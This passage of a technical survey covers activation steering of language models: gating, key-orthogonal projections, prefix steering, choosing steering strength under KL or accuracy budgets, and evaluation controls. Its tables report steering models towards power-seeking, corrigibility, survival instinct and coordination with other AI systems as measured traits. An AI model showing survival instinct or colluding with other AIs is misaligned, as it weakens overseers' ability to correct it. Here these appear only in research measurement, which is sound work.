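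Dalili and colleagues measured the effect of such misses with a simpler gate, based on the distance to the nearest unwanted examples. They added it to four steering methods on Llama 3.1 8B, all fitted to TruthfulQA. With the gate, accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU stayed close to the unsteered level, but the TruthfulQA score, which combines truthfulness and informativeness, was 1.8 to 4.5 points lower than without the gate. The drop was largest for COBRAS, which raised the score from 43.0 to 68.1 without the gate and to 63.6 with it.

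The gate opens for inputs that resemble the training examples, but an unfamiliar question may also lead the model to a false answer, which the gate would then leave uncorrected. The gate also doesn't reduce side effects once it is open. On TruthfulQA itself, COBRAS raised Llama's share of true answers from 45.1% to 82.8% but lowered its share of informative answers from 97.6% to 84.9%.

A compromise is to never close the gate fully. *Dr. No* (2026), which steers vision-language models to abstain from answering, includes an optional floor that keeps some steering when the evidence is weak. By the quadratic rule for collateral damage, a floor of 0.2 would cause about 4% of the full damage on irrelevant inputs. Relevant inputs that the gate misses would still get 20% of the full effect if the effect is proportional to strength, but that may not be enough to change an answer.

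### Protecting attention

To reduce the damage done while steering is on, Luo and colleagues remove harmful components from the steering vector. They study edits to *queries*. An attention head computes a query $q$ at the current position and a *key* $k_j$ at every position it can read. The softmax of the scores $q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of entries in a key, determines how much attention each position receives. Adding $\lambda r$ to the query changes the difference between two scores by

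$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{m}}\; r \cdot (k_i - k_j)$$

Attention therefore moves between two tokens unless $r$ is at right angles to the difference between their keys.

On ordinary tasks, most attention goes to a few tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of it. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. They found that steering often moved attention from the focus to the tail, which would explain why one steered model claimed a price was missing from a problem that included it.

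An edit to the query can act only by shifting attention, so blocking every shift would leave the edit with no effect. SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections) therefore removes only the components of $r$ along the main differences between focus keys and tail keys.

In an example that ignores the factor $\sqrt{m}$, two focus tokens have keys $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, a tail token has key $(0, 0)$, and the query is $(1, 0)$. The focus keys differ from the tail key mainly in the first entry, so the projection removes the first entry of the edit.

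| Added to the query | Attention to focus token 1 | Attention to focus token 2 | Attention to the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| $(-1, 1)$ | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| $(0, 1)$, after projection | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

SKOP's projection keeps attention away from the tail but does nothing to stop the second focus token from losing most of the attention it had. If the answer depends on that token, the model may still get it wrong.

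In real models, SKOP removes the directions that account for 90% of the squared key differences. It does this only in the 20% of heads where steering disturbs the focus most. The table compares SKOP on Llama 3.1 8B with the same kind of query steering without the projection.

| Measure | Unsteered | Query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking (1–4) | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Corrigibility (1–4) | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
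| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions (%) | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Science questions (%) | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| GSM8K (%) | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

The steering effects are almost equal, so weaker steering can't explain the better accuracy. This is stronger evidence than exists for most methods, though the size of the accuracy gap depends on the steering strength. Luo and colleagues edited every layer and head, and chose the strength that maximised the target behaviour regardless of its effect on other tasks. Gentler steering would presumably have reduced accuracy on those tasks less, leaving less to recover.

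SKOP uses examples of ordinary tasks, including maths and reasoning, to learn which keys to protect. Examples from a single domain gave comparable results, which makes it less likely that SKOP was tuned to the kinds of task in the test.

The benefit grew with the length of the text. Luo and colleagues tested one formatting rule on one model, steering it to put its answers in quotation marks while it looked up a value hidden in a long passage. At 16,000 tokens, the model found 97.8% of the values without steering, 88.2% with SKOP and 72.6% with query steering. It also followed the formatting rule more often with SKOP than with query steering, in 71.6% of responses compared with 36.4%.

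An edit to the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and the input to the feedforward block all at once. SKOP's formula doesn't cover such edits, so it offers no protection for the most common kind of steering.

### Steering only the first tokens

*One Token Can Be Enough* studies *prefix steering*, which edits activations only at the last prompt token and at most a few tokens after it. The effect can outlast the edit. In one example, editing only the last prompt token made the model begin its answer with "Sorry", and an ordinary refusal followed. Later tokens may be attending to the edited positions, or the model may be continuing from the words it has already written. The experiments do not separate these two explanations.

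A shorter edit can be stronger to make up for its length. Suppose full steering adds $\lambda r$ at a set of positions $S$, and a later token gives position $i$ the attention weight $a_i$. If the edits don't change these weights, editing only position $j$ contributes the same amount at a strength of

$$\beta = \lambda\, \frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

If four positions receive equal attention, steering all of them at a strength of 0.1 corresponds to steering one at 0.4. On OLMo 3 7B, the strength given by this formula matched the attention output of full steering better than the other strengths tried. A perfect match would presumably also copy the side effects of full steering, so strengths in the main experiments were chosen by their effect on behaviour and accuracy.

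Those experiments tested both added vectors and COAST on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The targets were refusal, sentiment, politeness and two rules for formatting the final answer to a maths problem. Steering only one or five tokens often kept most of the control of full steering and preserved more accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, or on the maths problems. It affected the format of answers even after long reasoning. Full steering gave stronger control in some cases. On OLMo 3 7B, schedules that gradually weakened the edit were not consistently better than stopping early.

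The comparison may favour short prefixes somewhat, because added vectors were tested only at strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Full steering at an untested strength, such as 0.3, might have offered a similar balance.

If the edit makes the model start refusing a harmless request, the model usually keeps refusing even after steering stops. The method also can't control problems that arise later, such as a story that turns violent after several paragraphs. *One Token Can Be Enough* leaves tasks that need control at several stages to future work.

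## Choosing the steering strength and the penalty weight

Every method described so far leaves the researcher at least one number to choose, usually a steering strength, a penalty weight or a limit. That number determines how much damage to accept for a given gain. The table of five interventions in the first section showed that a limit can select a compromise that no penalty weight selects.

### Compromises that no weight selects

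Suppose we can choose among three interventions, where A leaves the model unsteered. The last three columns show the gain minus $\lambda$ times the damage.

| Intervention | Gain | Damage | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | **0.5** | **0** | −0.5 |

B scores higher than A only if $\lambda$ is below 1.33, and higher than C only if $\lambda$ is above 3, so B does not score highest at any $\lambda$. However, a damage limit of 0.3 rules out C and makes B the best choice.

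A penalty weight sets a fixed amount of gain that offsets each unit of damage. Moving from A to B gains 1.33 per unit of damage, and moving from B to C gains 3. If the first step raises the weighted score, the second does too, so the score is highest at either A or C, never at B. The same thing happens wherever the gain per unit of damage rises as steering gets stronger. If the whole trade-off curve bends this way, a weighted sum finds only its two ends, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains. Trying more weights doesn't help, according to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), which compares such methods on structural design problems.

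B is the best choice only if the limit applies to every response. If the limit applies to the average, a researcher could use C on a random 60% of prompts and leave the rest unsteered. The average gain would be 0.6 and the average damage 0.3, which beats B.

A *budget*, meaning a limit on damage, is easy to apply to a list of finished candidates, as Raj does with accuracy budgets. A damage limit can always be met if zero strength is allowed, but a required minimum effect may be impossible to meet.

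Sweeping over many strengths and plotting gain against damage takes more work but also shows how the curve bends. Another option is the weighted Chebyshev norm, which can recover the complete frontier (*Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, 2022). It scores each candidate by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal, here a gain of 1 with no damage. If damage counts double, the shortfalls are 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 1 for C, so B is the best choice.

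Budgets are harder to enforce while training a vector. One approach is to adjust the penalty weight during training until the damage meets the limit. In a blog post about training with several losses, Korshunova points out that this is still a linear trade-off. When the trade-off curve wasn't convex, gradient descent didn't seem to reach the frontier, and some solutions exceeded the limit. In the three-intervention example, raising the weight past 2 switches the choice from C straight to A.

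### A theory of steering strength

Whether real steering curves bend this way depends on how gain and damage grow with the steering strength. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derive both for a very simple model. It has one freely trained vector $h$ for each context and an output matrix that turns $h$ into logits, with no layers or normalisation in between.

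In the data, the vocabulary splits into equal-sized concepts that share no tokens, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token has one probability after any context from its own concept and a lower one after any other context. The model has learned these probabilities exactly.

The steering vector is the difference between the average $h$ on contexts that belong to the target concept and on contexts that don't. Because the logits are linear in $h$, steering with strength $\alpha$ changes the probability of token $z$ from $p(z)$ to

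$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Here $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of $z$ after the target contexts minus its average after the others. The table applies the formula to three tokens for the target concept "joy", using invented values.

| Token | $M$ | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ | $\alpha = 3$ | $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
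| ecstatic | 2 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| happy | 1 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| table | −1 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both "joy" tokens | | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

**Single tokens.** The probability of "happy" rises and then falls. To see why, differentiate the logarithm of the formula:

$$\frac{d \ln p_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = M(z) - \mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[M]$$

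As steering gets stronger, a token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the current average. Steering moves probability to tokens with high $M$, which raises the average until it exceeds all but the highest $M$. The probability of most tokens therefore peaks at some strength, and tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep gaining probability, so very strong steering makes the model repeat a few words.

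The total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve as the steering strength increases. If a concept contains neither the highest nor the lowest values of $M$, its probability approaches zero at very large strengths of either sign. The paper's text describes this probability as returning to its unsteered value, but the paper's formula gives zero.

**Cross-entropy.** This is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. For small strengths it rises by

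$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{contexts}}\big[\operatorname{Var}(M)\big]$$

Since the model has learned the data exactly, the increase equals the average KL divergence with the original model as the first argument. The formula is the Fisher expansion derived earlier, averaged over contexts.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. That follows from their assumption of perfect training, since any change to a perfect model makes it worse. A real model isn't at the optimum for any particular text, so an edit can occasionally help, as when LinEAS lowered DeepSeek 7B's perplexity on Wikipedia.

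They also prove that, at extreme steering strengths, a real transformer's output stops depending on the prompt, because normalisation makes everything but the steering vector negligible. The cross-entropy then levels off.

### Where the experiments agree and depart

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil and medicine.

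The cross-entropy results fit best. On a million tokens of web text, every model showed a U-shaped curve around zero strength and a plateau at large strengths. The probabilities of single tokens also rose and fell across models, though the plots show only the eight most likely tokens at a strength of 200. At middle and late layers, these were mostly words related to the concept, such as "terror" and "destruction" for evil, but at early layers they were less often related. The values of $M$ generally predicted the dominant tokens only for steering at the final layer.

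The S-shaped curve for the whole concept is less well supported. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say that it held "more often" than not. It was less regular at early layers, in Llama 2 and for harder concepts such as lying. In some cases punctuation became the most likely token, and the text degenerated. In others the concept seemed to appear, fade and return. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the judge model caused part of this pattern by counting words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judge prompt removed much of the early spike, but the researchers wrote it after seeing the mismatch with the theory, so the improved fit is weaker evidence for the theory.

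### Why an S-shaped gain favours a budget

If the gain follows an S-shaped curve and the damage grows with the square of the strength, varying the penalty weight can skip most of the useful range of strengths. In a hypothetical example, a concept has a probability of 1% without steering, each unit of strength raises its log-odds by 1, and the damage at strength $\alpha$ is $0.02\alpha^2$.

| Strength | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
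|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the concept | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Damage | 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

As the weight on damage falls below about 1.18, the best strength jumps from 0.3 to 5, and no weight gives the concept a probability between about 1% and 60%. Limiting damage to 0.32 instead gives a strength of 4 and a probability of 36%.

Gradient training can miss the best strength for a given weight. With a weight of 1, the best strength is about 5.4, but gradient ascent from zero would stop at a local optimum of about 0.35, which is not the overall best strength for any weight. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) notes that weighted sums can reach otherwise inaccessible parts of a frontier through local optima like this. But the result then depends on where training starts as well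 as on the weight.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt and hasn't degenerated. They would then search below it for the strength that makes the concept most present while keeping cross-entropy within a limit. They don't test this procedure. Their theory implies that the best strength varies between prompts, because a token's probability peaks at different strengths in different contexts.

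### Converting a KL budget into a strength

For small edits, the Fisher matrix $F$ gives the strength directly. Setting the approximate KL divergence equal to a budget of $\varepsilon$ nats gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top F v = \varepsilon, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{v^\top F v}}$$

With a sensitivity of $v^\top F v = 4$ and a budget of 0.02 nats, the strength is $\sqrt{0.04/4} = 0.1$. A vector with a sensitivity of 16 gets a strength of 0.05, so both vectors disturb the output equally. Doubling the budget increases the strength by only 41%.

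The formula is unreliable for large edits. Entesari and colleagues point out that it can overestimate or underestimate the KL divergence. In the earlier example of a rare token, the estimate was 40 times too low. If the token instead starts at a probability of 0.5 and its logit rises by 5, the estimate is 3.1 nats, while the true divergence, with the steered model as the first argument, is 0.65 nats.

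Large edits are especially likely when the model assigns almost all of the probability to one next token. The sensitivity is then close to zero, so the formula allows a strength so large that the formula no longer holds. With a sensitivity of 0.0004, the same budget would allow a strength of 10.

The budget also applies to only one token. If each of 100 tokens diverges by 0.02 nats, the whole response diverges by 2 nats. KL divergence also measures the intended change along with any side effects, so even the clean swap of "Italy" and "France" in the miniature model would exceed a budget of 0.02 nats.

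Measuring the divergence directly avoids the approximation. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) tries a fixed set of strengths and uses the largest one that keeps the next-token divergence KL(original ‖ steered) below a threshold. This requires computing the output for several strengths, and the other two problems remain.

### A bound that includes curvature

*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* uses a KL budget when steering reasoning models to write shorter solutions. Its method, Activation-Steered Compression (ASC), computes the average difference between activations on concise and verbose solutions to 50 problems. It adds this vector at every generated token, with a strength $\gamma$ meant to keep the KL divergence below 0.001 nats.

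The derivation assumes that $v$ has length 1. To a first approximation, steering changes the logits by $\gamma J v$, where $J$ contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each entry of the activation. This change has length $\gamma a$, where $a = \lVert Jv \rVert_2$. If $J$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance the activation moves, the error in this approximation is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} L \gamma^2$.

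The KL divergence with the original model first is at most a quarter of the squared length of the logit change, because the covariance matrix of the softmax never stretches a vector by more than a factor of ½. Together, these give

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) \le \tfrac{1}{4}\left(a\gamma + \tfrac{1}{2} L\gamma^2\right)^2$$

To find the strength, the paper expands the square, drops the $\gamma^4$ term, solves the remaining cubic equation and multiplies the solution by a safety factor of $1 - L\gamma/(4a)$. With $a = 1$, $L = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the cubic gives 0.051 and the safety factor lowers it to 0.045. The cubic isn't necessary, since taking the square root of the bound leaves a quadratic equation with the solution

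$$\gamma = \frac{-a + \sqrt{a^2 + 4L\sqrt{\varepsilon}}}{L}$$

This gives 0.0505, the largest strength that the bound allows. Ignoring curvature would give $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}/a = 0.063$, which is too high.

The paper estimates $a$ as the median over 50 activations and $L$ as the 95th percentile. About half of the activations are more sensitive than the median, so the guarantee may not hold for them.

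The next table shows accuracy and average solution length before and after steering on two sets of maths problems. The last column gives the length for the other compression method that produced the shortest solutions. The first two models are versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason.

| Model | Problems | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Tokens, shortest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
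| Qwen 7B | MATH500 | 88.8 → 89.0 | 3,984 → 1,543 | 1,852 |
| | GSM8K | 88.6 → 88.6 | 1,080 → 536 | 550 |
| Llama 8B | MATH500 | 89.2 → 89.2 | 3,554 → 2,353 | 2,830 |
| | GSM8K | 89.1 → 89.3 | 2,610 → 850 | 914 |
| QwQ 32B | MATH500 | 93.8 → 94.2 | 4,508 → 2,222 | 3,316 |
| | GSM8K | 96.5 → 96.4 | 1,530 → 830 | 977 |

Steering shortens the solutions by 34% to 67% with almost no change in accuracy. On GSM8K with the two smaller models, a prompt that limits each step to a few words does nearly as well. The 50 problems come from the same data sets used for testing, but this probably matters little, because a vector from GSM8K gave 88.8% accuracy and 1,631 tokens on MATH500 with Qwen, close to the result with the vector from MATH500.

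The results are weaker evidence for the rule that sets the strength. With a budget of 0.001 nats, the bound lets the whole logit vector move by at most 0.063 at each token, so changes this small would have to add up over many tokens to halve a solution. That is possible, but the paper doesn't report its estimates of $a$ and $L$ or the measured divergence, so readers can't check whether the strengths used, between 0.275 and 0.50, stay within the budget.

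The paper also shows that the strength chosen for Qwen on MATH500 is close to the point where accuracy starts to fall. But the budget must also be chosen, and without curvature, quadrupling it would double the strength. Using a KL budget therefore means tuning the budget instead of the strength, but the same budget may suit several models and vectors. ASC used 0.001 for all three.

### Settings that depend on each other

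Training with a hinge loss also requires a margin, the lead at which the loss reaches zero. A margin of 0 leaves no spare lead for new prompts. At 100, the largest margin that Stoehr and colleagues tried, training would hardly ever reach the required lead, so the penalties alone would determine the size of the edit. The same penalty weights can therefore give a weak or a strong edit, depending on the margin.

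Layer and strength also need to be tuned together. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) steers a model to write more like a human user and tests three strengths at each of 31 layers. At layers 11 to 13, the highest strength worked best. From layer 16 onwards, it was often no better than the lowest, and at layers 19 to 31 it was sometimes worse. A researcher who fixed the strength first could easily choose the wrong layer. Fixing the layer first, as Raj does, takes less compute than a joint search but may miss a layer with a slightly smaller effect and much less damage.

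There may be no single right layer. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), the layers selected for five methods of steering Qwen2.5-3B on one behaviour ranged from 11 to 25, yet their validation scores ranged only from 0.835 to 0.864. Across methods, the most commonly selected strengths had the smallest and largest magnitudes available, 1 and 3. When the best value is at the edge of the range, the range was probably too narrow.

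The strength used in training also matters. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice for trained vectors, which is to train at a fixed strength of 1 or at randomly sampled strengths, then search for the best strength to use afterward. The search requires generating hundreds of responses for each vector. Any penalty applied in training holds only for the training strength, so it gives less protection if the vector is later used at a higher strength.

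Bao and colleagues instead train the strength together with the vector. For activations with $n$ entries, they recommend, based on their analysis, a learning rate proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ for the strength and $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the vector, so that neither dominates the updates. These rates and the starting sizes still need tuning, but only once for each layer of a model, and can then be reused for every new vector. Because the strength is trained to reduce the loss, it won't account for side effects unless the loss includes them.

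### Tuning on the test behaviour

Choosing the best strength on the same prompts that measure success makes a method look better than it is. Suppose ten strengths all have a true success rate of 50%, and a researcher tests each on 100 prompts, so each measured rate has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average. Stoehr and colleagues tried 64 settings for each method, and the best of 64 would average about 62% under the same assumptions. The measured score is therefore inflated more for methods with more settings to tune.

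Very small tuning sets cause a related problem. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) selects the layer and strength that express a trait most strongly while keeping average coherence at 75 or above. This coherence budget is sensible, but the first search tests each combination on only five questions, so chance can determine which one scores highest or appears to meet the budget.

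The remedy is to choose the settings on data separate from the test set. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a preliminary vector from 180 training examples and selects the strength on another 120, without using the test set for either step. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which studies sycophancy, splits its questions in half and fixes each strength before testing, although 12% to 15% of its test questions overlapped with those used for tuning. It selects the strength with the largest effect relative to random vectors and doesn't consider whether the output degrades. Its separate data therefore reduce the bias that tuning adds to the estimated effect, but they don't prevent it from selecting a strength that degrades the output.

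Comparing methods also requires a common standard for damage. Heyman and Vandeputte compare methods at equal coherence, finding each method's strength by a binary search between 0 and 10. The search relies on coherence falling steadily as the strength rises. Side effects should also be measured on data that wasn't used to choose the strength, because a strength that narrowly passes an accuracy budget on one set of questions may have passed by luck, in which case its accuracy on those questions overstates its true accuracy.

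## What steering costs in measured performance

Raj tested whether CAA settings chosen under an accuracy budget still meet it on new questions, and whether they damage abilities that the budget doesn't cover. He chose each layer and strength on one set of data, then tested them unchanged on other data.

### Freezing the setting before the test

Raj steered Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B towards and away from seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Each behaviour was tested with questions that offer two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. The behaviour score is the average probability of that answer. Raj divided the questions for each behaviour into three sets, one for computing the steering vector, one for choosing the layer and strength,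 and one for the final test.

He chose the layer by the behaviour score alone. He first tried every layer at strengths of −1 and 1, then tried nine strengths at each of the nine layers around the best one, and kept the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions. The chosen layers ranged from 11 to 16 in the three 32-layer models and from 17 to 19 in Qwen, which has 28 layers.

He applied the accuracy budgets of 1, 3 and 5 points only after that. He used the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene).

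The intended effect was almost the same size on new questions as on the questions used for selection. Across the 109 distinct settings with a nonzero strength, the average gain in probability was 12.5 percentage points on the selection questions and 12.4 on the test questions. The rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945. Many of these settings share a vector and differ only in strength, which makes a high correlation more likely, but the nearly equal averages show that the selection caused little overfitting.

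Accuracy was less dependable. The table covers 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction at each budget.

| Budget (points) | Nonzero strength chosen | Effect confirmed | Accuracy confirmed | Both confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 | 56 | – | – | 43 (77%) |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero settings. The 1-point budget gave a confirmed setting for only 16% of all 56 combinations, because 32 of them had no useful strength that met it. Raising the budget from 1 point to 3 made far more combinations usable, and raising it to 5 added few more.

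Sampling noise explains part of the failure at the 1-point budget. Suppose steering changes the answers to 4% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. Accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval still reaches about one point below zero, so the setting is borderline. With a budget this tight, a setting passes mainly if it has little effect or happens to do well on the selection questions, and in the second case it will probably fail on new ones. Raj acknowledges that low survival at this budget may reflect cautious intervals more than real damage.

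### Losses the budget did not cover

Raj also tested the settings chosen at the 3-point budget on two datasets that were not used to choose them. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, rose by 6.63% on average, or about 0.064 nats per token. Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell by 10.24 points on average, more than three times the loss allowed on the protected tests.

The GSM8K loss is uncertain for any single setting. Only 14 of the 56 conditions had a confidence interval that supported a decrease. Raj used just 64 questions, too few to show that steering was harmless in the other 42. If steering changes a fifth of the answers, the interval extends about 11 points to either side, so a loss of 10 points could go undetected. All conditions also share the same 64 questions, so the average is less certain than it would be with 56 separate samples.

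The loss grew with the relative dose, which is the length of the added vector relative to that of the activations. The correlation between dose and loss was 0.71, and the rank correlation was 0.57. A few strongly steered conditions may therefore account for much of the average loss.

Performance on GSM8K probably fell more partly because its answers are longer. A question on MMLU or ARC-Challenge requires a single choice, while a GSM8K word problem requires a chain of correct steps, with steering active throughout. If steering added a 1% chance of error to each of ten steps, a model that otherwise solved every problem would solve about 90% of them. A budget based on multiple-choice tests could easily miss a 1% increase in error per step.

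Steering one behaviour also changed others. Raj steered each behaviour at a relative dose of 0.2 and measured the other six, at seven depths in each model. The average absolute change was about 3.6 points of probability at 42% of the model's depth, against 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths. Of the 28 layers Raj had chosen for steering, 15 lie at 42% depth. Choosing a layer only by its effect on the target behaviour may therefore favour layers where steering changes other behaviours most. The cosine similarity between two vectors correlated only weakly with these side effects (rank correlation 0.29).

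### From multiple choice to free text

A vector that changes which of two answers a model picks may not affect the model's writing in the same way. Raj tested three behaviours on 24 open-ended prompts each, again at the 3-point budget. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated from 0 to 4 how strongly each response showed the behaviour, without being told which responses came from steered models.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
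|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Hallucination rose with steering in either direction, which looks more like general damage to the model than control of the trait. Raj did not check the judge's ratings against human ones, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

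The table also leaves out the worst failures. Llama 3.1 was still generating text after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when steered away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Raj removed these prompts from the comparison for all three conditions. Multiple-choice benchmarks cannot detect this failure because the model never has to finish a text.

Sycophancy vectors also lost strength when the subject changed. Raj computed one vector from questions about language research and another from political questions, then tested each on the other subject. The vectors had an effect in the intended direction in 14 of 16 conditions, but the effect was clear in only 9. In the 9 conditions with a clear effect on the original subject, a median of 46.5% of that effect carried over to the other subject.

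### Matching controls by length or by KL divergence

To show that a particular vector caused a change in behaviour, researchers compare it with random vectors. These usually have the same length, but vectors of equal length can disrupt the output to very different degrees. The steering vector might therefore change the behaviour more than the random ones do only because it disrupts the output more.

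The Fisher approximation from the earlier sections makes this precise. Let $g$ be the direction in which the behaviour score rises fastest. If researchers adjust the strength of a vector $v$ until it causes a KL divergence of $\kappa$, the score changes by approximately

$$\Delta s \approx \sqrt{2\kappa}\; \frac{v \cdot g}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}}$$

Suppose a steering vector of length 1 raises the score by 2, and a random vector of length 1 raises it by 0.5. The sensitivities $v^\top F v$ are 0.16 and 0.01, so the KL divergences are 0.08 and 0.005 nats. To cause the same divergence as the steering vector, the random vector must be four times as long, and it then also raises the score by 2. The steering vector therefore looks specific to the behaviour when compared with a random vector of equal length, but not when compared with one that causes equal KL divergence.

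Raj used both, with 20 random vectors of each kind per setting. For the KL controls, he matched the average next-token KL divergence on prompts from the other six behaviours, with the original model as the first argument. He also built *label-shuffled* vectors, which follow the CAA method but swap the two answers in a random half of the pairs. The counts below combine his results for the four models.

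| Control | Average gain | Settings where CAA beat nearly all controls |
|---|---|---|
| CAA itself | 0.124 | – |
| Matched on length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Matched on off-target KL | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |
| Label-shuffled | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |

"Nearly all" means that CAA's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the controls, which is close to the highest value when there are 20 vectors. This column is more informative than the averages because a random vector is as likely as its opposite, so the effects would mostly cancel in an average even if each one were large. The counts show that disruption alone rarely produces CAA's effect, although the KL controls came close enough to matter in 17 settings and the length controls in 4.

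A control matched on KL divergence tests whether the steering vector produces more of the intended effect than random vectors whose side effects are the same by one measure on one set of prompts. It still doesn't show that the steering is harmless.

### Controls that resemble the vector

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used CAA to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic and scored 128 questions by the difference between two answers' logits. They compared CAA with 320 controls of each of three kinds. They adjusted every vector to cause between 0.09 and 0.11 nats of KL divergence on unrelated prompts, averaged over 16 tokens, and never used the behaviour score to set a strength. CAA moved the score by 4.23.

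| Control | Spread of cosine similarity with CAA | 95th percentile of effect | Controls stronger than CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random in all directions | 0.01 | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random within the eight main directions of variation | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 |
| CAA with random signs | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 |

The spread is the standard deviation. The controls in the first row still produced 26.5% of CAA's effect on average, so disrupting this model in an arbitrary direction made it somewhat less sycophantic. Raj steered both toward and away from sycophancy, so his averages could hardly show such a shift, which would count as a loss in the first case and a gain in the second.

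The last row uses nearly the same recipe as Raj's label-shuffled vectors. This comparison is demanding because the controls often point in almost the same direction as the vector being tested. In the CAA example from the first section, the two pairs gave the differences $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, which average to $(2, 0)$. Reversing both pairs gives $(-2, 0)$, reversing one gives $(0, 1)$ or $(0, -1)$, and reversing neither leaves $(2, 0)$, so one control in four is the steering vector itself.

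More pairs do not necessarily solve this. Random signs shrink the part that the pairs share, but they shrink everything else at the same rate. With $d_i$ for the difference from pair $i$ and $u$ for the steering vector scaled to length 1, the spread of the cosine similarity is approximately

$$A = \frac{\operatorname{rms}_i (d_i \cdot u)}{\operatorname{rms}_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2}$$

where rms is the root mean square. For this vector, the formula predicts a spread of 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. Luo and colleagues simulated the controls for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, and found spreads between 0.44 and 0.92.

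If all pairs gave the same direction, every label-shuffled control would be the steering vector or its opposite, and half of them would match its effect exactly. So the most consistent vectors would be the hardest to distinguish from these controls. This may be why CAA beat Raj's label-shuffled vectors in fewer settings than it beat the other controls.

The researchers fixed their pass criteria before the main test. CAA failed the comparison with the random-sign controls, with an adjusted p-value of 0.016 against a threshold of 0.01. It also failed a stricter criterion about the questions on which steering worked worst. The researchers stand by this negative result but do not treat it as proof that the vector is unspecific. All four controls that outperformed CAA had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with its vector. The criteria can be met, since a vector for continuing English text in French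 later passed a similar test on two models.

Many other directions came close to CAA's effect. Controls with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the CAA vector (an angle of about 73 degrees) reached 73% of its effect at the same KL divergence. The way the researchers built the controls may partly explain this, since nearly all the vectors that similar to CAA's came from the second and third kinds. Direction still mattered, because reversing the CAA vector moved the score by −3.90.

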